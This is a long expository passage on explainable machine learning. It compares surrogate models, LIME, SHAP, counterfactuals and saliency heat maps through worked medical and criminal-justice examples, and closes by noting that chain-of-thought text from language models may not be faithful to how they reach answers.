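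*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) presents the evidence against ProPublica's claim that COMPAS depends on race. The program's documentation describes a weighted sum in which a defendant's age has a linear effect. Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against age. They reasoned that a criminal record should only raise a score, so the lowest scores at each age should belong to people for whom only age counted. If the documentation were right, those lowest scores would form a straight line, but the slope changed with age. On the general score, they fell by about 0.056 per year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 per year from then until 50, and by 0.021 per year after that.

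A straight line cannot follow such a bend, and it gives the youngest defendants scores that are too low. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white ones, so a race term in a linear surrogate can make up some of the shortfall, even if COMPAS does not use race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their curved estimate of the age effect from the score and tried to predict the remainder. The typical error of a random forest was 0.533 without race as a feature and 0.524 with it. Three other methods gave similarly small differences.

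Rudin and Carlson go a little too far when they write that machine learning gives no evidence for ProPublica's claim once the age effect is subtracted. Adding race reduced the error slightly for all four methods. Rudin and colleagues concluded more cautiously that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. They had no data on 22 questionnaire items about education, work and substance abuse, which may be correlated with race, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

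Their test also has the same kind of weakness as the analysis they criticise. Predicting COMPAS scores well without race does not rule out that COMPAS uses race, because other features could stand in for race.

### Simplifications that fail on new data

Analysts normally measure fidelity on the same kind of data that they used to build the surrogate. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested fidelity on other kinds of data. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Researchers often compress the internal numbers of such networks into a few dimensions so that people can look at them. Friedman and colleagues ran each network with the compressed numbers in place of the original ones and compared its predictions with the original network's.

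One network learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. Its training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Researchers simplified the vectors the network used to find the matching bracket, in some tests to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often diverged from it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer detail the network needed for unfamiliar sequences.

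A different simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the network look more capable than it was. When the researchers forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket at each step, it did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

The problem also appeared in networks that Friedman and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Java code and then tested on three other programming languages. In one network, simplifying a single component reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java when the next character belonged to a word used earlier, and to as low as 61% on the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so the problem does not always appear with new kinds of data.

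These were small networks, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the percentages don't carry over to current models. But the gap has a more general cause, which is that simplifying a model to keep whatever varies most in one dataset can drop something that matters in another. A surrogate that a hospital has checked only on its own patients can fail in the same way. In a transplant clinic where everyone is under 75 and takes at least five medicines, the fall-prevention surrogate would disagree with the black box about every patient, so its fidelity would drop from 95% to zero.

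### Trust in a selective summary

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a surrogate can mislead people if it matches the model's outputs but leaves out what they would object to. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail. First, they asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. All of them rejected race and gender.

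Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students wanted. The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some participants. They also fitted three surrogates to its outputs, and randomly assigned each of 41 students to see either the model or one surrogate. The students then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

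| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between about 10% and either figure is much harder to attribute to chance. Fidelity can't explain it, because the surrogate the students trusted least had the highest fidelity of the three. The students' written reasons also focused on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning does not seem to have helped. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these surrogates to mislead people, so the study does not show how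 often surrogates do so by accident. But a company that wanted to hide an objectionable feature could use the same method.

The surrogates came from an extension of MUSE, a 2019 method that summarises a model by subgroup. An outer rule picks out a group, and inner rules describe how the model treats it. For the four-patient model, a summary with frailty in the outer rule and the drug in the inner rules would leave nothing out. MUSE also lets users choose the features that define the groups. Six more law students could use it to explore the bail model, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much. The students also knew to ask about race, whereas a doctor may have no reason to ask about frailty.

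### The pneumonia model

A computer can do some of that searching. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a readable model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using a program that checked every pair of features for interactions. The 46 features formed 1,035 pairs, of which the final model used ten. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

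Each fⱼ can be plotted as a curve, and each fⱼₖ as a heat map for one pair of features. Unlike a partial dependence plot, these graphs together are the complete model. On data from 14,199 patients, the model's area under the curve was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The graph for asthma showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A rule-based system had learned the same pattern in the mid-1990s, in a project to decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive.

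The most accurate models in that project were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, though they did not observe it. They could have fixed that problem, for example by removing the feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. The later readable model supported their worry, since its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason. In the readable model, Caruana and colleagues could remove such a term or redraw its curve by hand.

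This is the strongest argument for inspecting a whole model before anyone relies on it. As with a shortcut, further tests at the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. An explanation of one patient's score might have, but only if that patient had asthma and someone found the explanation odd.

The example also supports Rudin's preference for readable models over post hoc explanations, though a partial dependence plot of the neural network could have revealed the asthma pattern too, because asthma lowered the risk on average. The plot would fail if the effect had opposite signs in different groups, as the drug's does in the four-patient model. A readable model also needs careful reading in that case. In Caruana's form, but on the risk scale for simplicity, the four-patient model has a baseline of 0.40, a frailty term of ±0.10, a drug term of zero and a pair term of ±0.10. Someone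 who looked only at the drug's graph would again see a flat line.

Whether a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good model for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under usual care. The same model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

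## Attributing one prediction to its inputs

A doctor can rarely learn from a summary of a whole model why one patient got a high score. In the four-patient model, a patient who is frail and on the drug has a predicted risk of 60%, while the average prediction is 40%. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, explain the difference with a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides one prediction among the input features. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. For this patient, the three methods give correct answers that seem to contradict each other.

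### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a surrogate around one case instead of the whole population. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record, often thousands, and runs the black box f on each. It then looks for the simple model g, usually linear, that minimises

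Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple, in practice by limiting the number of features. Copies that resemble the patient x count for more:

π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

The analyst chooses σ, the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only very similar records affect the fit.

The four-patient model has only four possible records, so we can use all of them instead of sampling. Let the squared distance be the number of features that differ from the patient's. The patient's own record then has a weight of 1, and the fitted model a + b × F + c × D has these coefficients:

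| Neighbourhood | Weight of a record with one change | Frailty (b) | Drug (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Very narrow | almost 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The very wide fit is the same as the additive global surrogate, which gives the drug a coefficient of zero. The very narrow fit gives the drug a coefficient of 0.20, which is how far the prediction falls if we change the drug input to "no". But it gives a risk of zero for a patient who is neither frail nor on the drug, for whom the model predicts 40%. A doctor who saw only the coefficients could not tell whether a zero for the drug came from the model or from the analyst's choice of σ.

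A neighbourhood can also be too narrow. The fall-prevention model uses only age, with a cut-off of 75. For an 80-year-old, altered copies aged 78 to 82 are all above the cut-off and get the same flag, so the coefficient for age is zero. Plumb and colleagues warn that a zero coefficient can mean either that a feature has no effect or that its effect is a jump the local fit missed.

The altered copies are normally generated at random, so two runs can also give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fitting process. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that every linear model may fit poorly if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing users the result.

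LIME can be useful without precise coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that labelled online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Seeing the word in the explanation was enough for a developer to recognise that the classifier was using a shortcut.

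### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for the patient and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

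The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set of features S, meaning the expected prediction when we know only those features of the patient. One way to get it is to keep the patient's values for the features in S, fill in the rest from other patients' records, and average the model's outputs. For the patient who is frail and on the drug:

- v(nothing) = 0.40
- v(frailty) = (0.40 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.50
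- v(drug) = (0.20 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.40
- v(frailty and drug) = 0.60

The two features can be revealed one at a time in either order. If frailty comes first, the expected prediction rises from 0.40 to 0.50, then to 0.60 when the drug is revealed, so each feature adds 0.10. If the drug comes first, it adds nothing and frailty adds 0.20. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders, +0.15 for frailty and +0.05 for the drug.

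With M features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The pneumonia model's 46 features form about 70 trillion sets, so software either samples them or uses a faster method for a particular type of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

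SHAP values always add up to the prediction: 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it along with two other properties. Missing features get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that feature's contribution in every combination. The proof takes v as given, so an analyst who fills in the unknown features differently gets different numbers that satisfy the same three properties.

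The proof also does not make the numbers easy to interpret. Frailty alone raises the expected prediction by 10 points and the drug alone does not change it, so the other 10 points of the 20-point difference come from the combination. SHAP splits those 10 points equally between the two features without showing this in the display.

### Why +0.05 and −0.20 are both correct

The drug's SHAP value is +0.05, yet changing the drug input to "no" lowers the prediction by 0.20. The 0.20 compares the patient with an otherwise identical patient who is not on the drug. SHAP instead averages the drug's contribution over two cases. If the patient's frailty is already included, SHAP compares being on the drug with a mixture of patients, half of whom are also on it, so the contribution is 0.10. If frailty is not yet included, the drug's opposite effects on frail and non-frail patients cancel, so the contribution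 is zero and the average is 0.05.

We can also calculate SHAP values against a single reference patient. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the usual version, which fills in unknown features from a whole group, is the average of these single comparisons:

| Reference patient | Reference prediction | Frailty | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frail, not on the drug | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0 |
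| Frail, not on the drug | 0.40 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Not frail, on the drug | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Frail, on the drug | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

The second row is the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know how the score depends on the drug for this patient. The first row compares the patient with someone who has neither feature, and gives the drug an attribution of exactly zero. An analyst could defend either row, but if a chart omitted the reference patient, the doctor couldn't tell which row it showed.

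### Correlated features

The features in the four-patient model are independent. When features are correlated, the analyst must choose which patients' records to use for the unknown features. Interventional SHAP values use all patients' records, while conditional SHAP values use only those of patients who match the known features.

The fall-prevention model flags 40% of the hospital's patients. For an 80-year-old on six medicines, the interventional values are +0.60 for age and zero for medicines. The conditional values are +0.34 for age and +0.26 for medicines, even though the model ignores medicines. Medicines get credit because 380 of the 410 patients on five or more medicines are 75 or older, so knowing only that a patient takes that many medicines raises the expected prediction from 0.40 to 0.93.

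*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to use interventional or conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, because using conditional ones means confusing association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. They object that interventional values depend on combinations of features that never occur in the data, which can make the attributions for highly correlated features implausibly large.

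Conditional values also have practical problems. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that they are very sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that they are much harder to compute. Interventional values are better for checking whether a model uses a feature, for the same reason that ordinary shuffling is better for this in permutation importance. Conditional values are better for learning what a feature indicates about the likely score.

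You can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version someone has used. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional expectations but then often assumed that features were independent to make the calculation easier, which gives interventional values. The term "interventional" is also ambiguous. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), it means filling in the unknown features using a causal model of how features affect one another, which requires information that ordinary SHAP software does not have.

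### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) objects that methods like LIME force a trade-off between how accurate an approximation is, how easy it is to understand and how many cases it covers. It proposes telling people which change to the inputs would have changed the result. These explanations have a fixed form: the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed the same, the score would have been p′. Ideally, the change to the inputs is as small as possible.

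With the four-patient model's 50% alert threshold, two counterfactuals explain the alert for the patient who is frail and on the drug:

- If the patient had not been on the drug, the risk would have been 40% and there would have been no alert.
- If the patient had not been frail, the risk would have been 20% and there would have been no alert.

Both statements are true, and each changes only one feature, but a doctor needs both to see that the alert depended on the combination of the drug and frailty. A doctor who saw only the first might conclude that the drug causes alerts, although patients who are on it and not frail have the lowest scores of all. The second alone might lead the doctor to blame frailty, although frail patients off the drug trigger no alerts.

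If a program displays only the smallest input change that would have reversed a decision, its choice depends on how it measures size. The sepsis formula gives a 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 a risk of 45%, which is above the alert threshold of 30%. The patient would have avoided an alert if their lactate had been 2.7 or their age had been 53. The lactate change is smaller in millimoles per litre and years (1.3 against 17), but the age change is smaller in milligrams per decilitre and decades (1.7 against about 12).

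*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several different counterfactuals and considering what they can change. It also warns that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original case. The smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer may be barely visible and produce something unlike any real photograph.

Counterfactuals are attractive mainly because people can use them without understanding the model, and anyone can check one by running the model again. But a true counterfactual describes only one alternative, so people can learn little from it about other patients.

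### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. Most expected the methods to agree on the most important features, their order and the direction of their effects, but not on the numbers themselves.

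The researchers turned these expectations into six measures of agreement, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common. They compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input. The tests covered two tables of personal records (COMPAS and German credit data), news articles and photographs.

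For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed even less on the news classifier, where most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two of the gradient methods' rankings of single pixels was 0.001.

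The methods disagree partly because they measure different things, so different rankings can all be correct. In the sepsis formula, for example, the slopes of z for the 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 are 0.5 for lactate and 0.04 for age, so lactate ranks first. Multiplying each slope by the patient's value gives 2.0 for lactate and 2.8 for age, so age ranks first. SHAP multiplies each slope by the distance between the patient's value and the average. If the average patient is 60 with a lactate of 2, lactate gets 1.0 and age gets 0.4, so lactate ranks first again.

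In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, the two gradient methods that report slopes agreed with each other, as did the two that take the input's value into account, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The pairs measure different things, so disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong.

Disagreement between explanations becomes a problem when users have no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When SHAP was one of the two conflicting options, they chose it 67% of the time.

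### What a SHAP value cannot guarantee

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP cannot reliably answer this for a broad class of models. Their theorem concerns small changes around one case, such as whether a slightly higher lactate would raise or lower the score. It rests on three assumptions:

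- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average over the baseline. When a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods, both meet these conditions.
- The feature varies continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes cases outside the small range in question.
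- The model could behave in any of the ways the user wants to distinguish within that range, and could follow simple joined-up straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model does not. The theorem says that for any rule based only on the attributions, the worst-case values satisfy

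specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing does equally well. If a rule detects the behaviour at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed specificity is at most 20%.

A feature's SHAP value doesn't show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose a model's only feature is lactate, and it predicts a risk of 45% at a lactate of 4 and 25% on average. Lactate then has a SHAP value of +0.20, whether predicted risk is rising or falling at 4. Both are possible in a flexible model, because its predictions at other lactate levels can keep the average at 25%.

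The theorem rules out any general guarantee that SHAP values reveal the direction of a feature's local effect, or even whether the feature has one. This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still work on the models that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The tests measured the effects of small changes, which favours methods based only on the model's behaviour near the input being explained.

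Bilodeau and colleagues cite a medical study in which researchers drew this kind of inference. The study examined who should be eligible for cancer trials, and the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. This does not follow. In the four-patient model, the drug gets a SHAP value of exactly zero against a reference patient with neither feature, but changing the drug alone moves the prediction by 20 points.

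*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Its proposed solution is to attribute the prediction to groups of features. In our example, frailty and the drug would together receive +0.20, which avoids an arbitrary split but does not show how the two combine.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model again. In one example, they check whether a model responds to any of ten features, assuming that its output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would produce no false alarms and detect more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by over 1%. One extra run is enough to check the drug in the four-patient model.

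A dishonest developer can also manipulate these explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a model that discriminated purely by race but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. An auditor should not rely on these methods alone when the developer has something to hide.

### What defenders say

Defenders of Shapley values reply that each number is the answer to a specific question, and that problems arise when people report the number without the question. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should deliberately choose the reference group. The attributions then explain why this patient's prediction differs from that group's. A hospital could compare a patient with everyone on the ward, with patients who did not trigger an alert, or with the same patient off the drug.

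This is a good answer to the complaint that SHAP values are arbitrary, because each value follows from the question being asked. The +0.05 is the drug's average contribution to the difference between this patient and the whole population, and the +0.20 comes from comparing the patient with a frail patient not on the drug. The answer also explains much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found.

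It does not overcome Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because even a well-stated question about the average patient differs from a question about small changes to this one. A bar labelled "drug: +0.05" could also lead a doctor to think that changing the drug input would lower the score by five points, when it would lower it by 20. The display should at least name the comparison group, and if doctors are likely to ask about the drug, it should also show the prediction without it.

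### Recent tests on healthcare data

Researchers still have no generally accepted way to choose a method. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and concluded that no approach was best for every purpose. Only 44% of the papers proposed any validation centred on the people who would use the explanations.

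In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchors, applying each to a random forest of 100 trees. They used four public health datasets of 520 to 26,284 records, which covered caesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early signs of diabetes. They measured fidelity by how close the explanation's reconstructed probability was to the forest's, and by how often the two gave the same yes-or-no answer. They also measured how similarly LIME and SHAP ranked the top features, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship.

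| Dataset | LIME: closeness of probability | LIME: same answer | LIME and SHAP: rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.89 | 93% | 0.46 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.83 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 0.88 | 98% | 0.16 |
| Early diabetes | 0.79 | 92% | 0.66 |

The eye-disease result is the most worrying because LIME's surrogate matched the forest's prediction for only 54% of patients. For almost half of them, it therefore explained a decision the forest had not made. The forest was only 68% accurate on this dataset.

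SHAP scored a perfect 1.000 for closeness of probability on all four datasets. Qureshi and colleagues point out that this was inevitable, because TreeSHAP values add up exactly to a forest's output. The score is not evidence that the individual values are useful. An attribution that gave frailty −0.30 and the drug +0.50 would also add up to 0.60 and get a perfect score. Plumb and colleagues propose the harder test of using the explanation of one case to predict the model's output for similar cases. An explanation that only reproduces the patient's own prediction can fail this test badly, even though it passes the first.

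Qureshi and colleagues also added a little random noise to the inputs. On average, each patient's SHAP values changed by a total of at most 0.013, and their LIME values by between 0.042 and 0.067. This suggests SHAP is steadier than LIME on this forest. But the noise could turn a yes-or-no answer into a value no patient could have, so the test does not show how the explanations would respond to realistic differences between patients.

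Anchors searches for a rule that is almost always enough to produce the same prediction, such as "frail and on the drug" for an alert in the four-patient model. When the researchers required rules to hold at least 90% of the time, the average rule covered 36% of patients in the early-diabetes data but only 2% in the eye-disease data, where rules averaged 11 conditions. With a 99% requirement, the eye-disease rules averaged 17 conditions and covered about 1% of patients.

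The paper also gives an example in which adding a small amount of noise to one patient's record changed the Anchors rule. The first rule applies to people aged 47 or younger and the second to people over 58. Noise that small could not have added more than ten years to the patient's age, so at least one rule must be wrong for this patient or belong to someone else. The example is therefore poor evidence that Anchors is unstable, although the average results show that small amounts of noise often changed the features in its rules.

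## Heat maps and written reasons that look right but may not be faithful

Clinicians can read a heat map or a paragraph of reasons without understanding Shapley values. A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output, and a language model can write reasons for its output in ordinary medical prose. Both explain one case at a time, and both can be plausible without being faithful to how the system produced its output.

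### How software draws a heat map

The simplest kind is a gradient map. It shows how quickly the model's score f would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The value for pixel j is the size of that slope:

Mⱼ = | ∂f / ∂xⱼ |

Software works backwards through the network, combining the slopes of each layer, and gets the slopes for all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale X-ray in a single pass. Estimating them by altering one pixel at a time would take 50,176 extra runs.

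Slopes describe only the effect of small changes, so they can miss a sudden jump, just as LIME can miss the age cut-off in the fall-prevention model. When an X-ray classifier is already almost certain of pneumonia, slopes can also be close to zero, even for the pixels that made it certain. Gradient maps tend to look speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different slopes.

Grad-CAM gives smoother pictures because it works with larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector k produces a grid Aₖ that records how strongly its pattern appears in each place. In the last such layer of a typical network, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding roughly to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM gives each detector a weight, which is the average slope of the score over the Z cells of its grid, and then adds up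 the weighted grids:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Software stretches the 49 results to the size of the X-ray and colours them. The smooth outlines come from the stretching, so they can suggest more precision than the calculation has. The "max(0, …)" also removes every region that counted against the diagnosis, so a doctor looking at a pneumonia map can't see the evidence that lowered the score.

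### Where the model looked, but not what it found there

Suppose one cell of the grid covers the part of the lung next to the heart. One detector responds to cloudy lung and has a value of 3 in that cell. Another responds to the outline of the heart and has a value of 1. Both are zero everywhere else. Two networks could use these detectors in completely different ways:

| | Weight on cloudy lung | Weight on heart outline | Heat in the cell |
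|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Network B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 |

The two heat maps are identical. A radiologist would probably approve of both, since the hot spot lies over the diseased lung, but network B's prediction does not depend on the disease.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make this point in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, using a heat map from a network that detects pneumonia. A clinician who looks at the hot region cannot tell whether the network responded to an opacity in the lung, to the shape of the heart border, or to a texture produced by the imaging equipment. People tend to fill the gap by assuming that the network used whatever they would have used themselves. (The example is part of a wider argument against relying on explanations of individual outputs.)

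To tell the two networks apart, the radiologist would have to change the contents of the hot region, for example by removing the cloudiness and leaving the heart's outline intact, and then run the model again. Covering the whole region would not distinguish them, because the score would fall for both. So a heat map can be faithful about location and still mislead people about the reason.

### Tests of heat maps

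Some heat maps do not even faithfully show which parts of an image influenced the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a faithful map should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same pictures after the upper layers had become random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network, and outlines look plausible because the objects people care about have them.

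A method that fails this test is a poor guide to what a network has learned. Passing the test proves much less, because a heat map can depend on the network's weights and still represent them inaccurately.

Two later studies compared saliency methods on chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on pneumonia and collapsed lungs. They checked whether the maps matched the marked areas of disease, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar when the network was retrained or given a different design. Every method failed at least one check. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally located disease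 best but did worse than the radiologists, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape.

Comparing a heat map with a radiologist's outline of the disease measures plausibility. If the map misses the disease, it may misrepresent a network that did use the diseased area, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. Only tests that alter the network or the image, such as randomizing the network's weights, can help distinguish these cases.

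More recently, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, proposed a standard set of checks. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, list four criteria:

| Criterion | What an evaluator measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar explanations |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches what experts consider relevant |
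| Fidelity | Whether the explanation matches how the model works |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps a clinician do the task |

Their "fidelity" is what other authors call faithfulness. The paper presents the researchers' views, not FDA policy. It sets no pass marks because these would depend on the task.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion at a known position. They compared two ways of explaining a network that detects lesions. Eigen CAM displays the main pattern of variation in the network's internal grids. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and records how much the prediction changes. When the researchers varied the radiation dose or rotated the images, the heat maps changed noticeably even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's maps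 overlapped better with the real lesions and did better on fidelity, which is not surprising, since only Ablation CAM measures effects on the prediction.

One of their examples is hard to accept because the result counts against both heat maps. They erased the hottest region from two images and ran the network again. The prediction stayed the same both times, so the network did not need either region to make it. Yet they count the map that barely changed as low fidelity and the one that changed a lot as higher fidelity.

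The order of the checks is also questionable. Lago and colleagues want a method to pass checks for consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before clinicians spend time on it. Yet they describe a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. A map highlighting that information would be faithful but implausible, and an evaluator who rejected it as implausible would discard evidence that the classifier uses a shortcut. Their separate advice to evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently is better.

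Many researchers do not carry out such checks. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of about 409 brain-imaging studies, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) complain that researchers often choose an explanation method without considering its weaknesses.

### How an odd-looking map can help

Heat maps have been useful for finding faults. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source. The networks were very accurate on new images from the same sources but much less accurate on images from elsewhere.

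The heat maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues also trained another network to redraw positive images so that they resembled negative ones, and it altered the same markers. When they edited images directly, they found that the markers affected the scores, which the heat maps had only suggested.

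This worked because anyone can see that a network shouldn't rely on letters in the corner of an X-ray. If the networks had recognised the source from a faint texture across the lungs, the maps would have looked reassuring, and nobody would have had a reason to edit the images. A developer should therefore investigate an odd heat map, but take little reassurance from sensible ones.

### Reasons written by language models

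A large language model is a neural network that generates text one short piece at a time. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For a diagnosis, the steps might list the patient's symptoms, compare two diseases and choose one. Unlike a heat map, this text names the finding that supposedly mattered. But the same network produces both the text and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the text describes how the network reached the answer.

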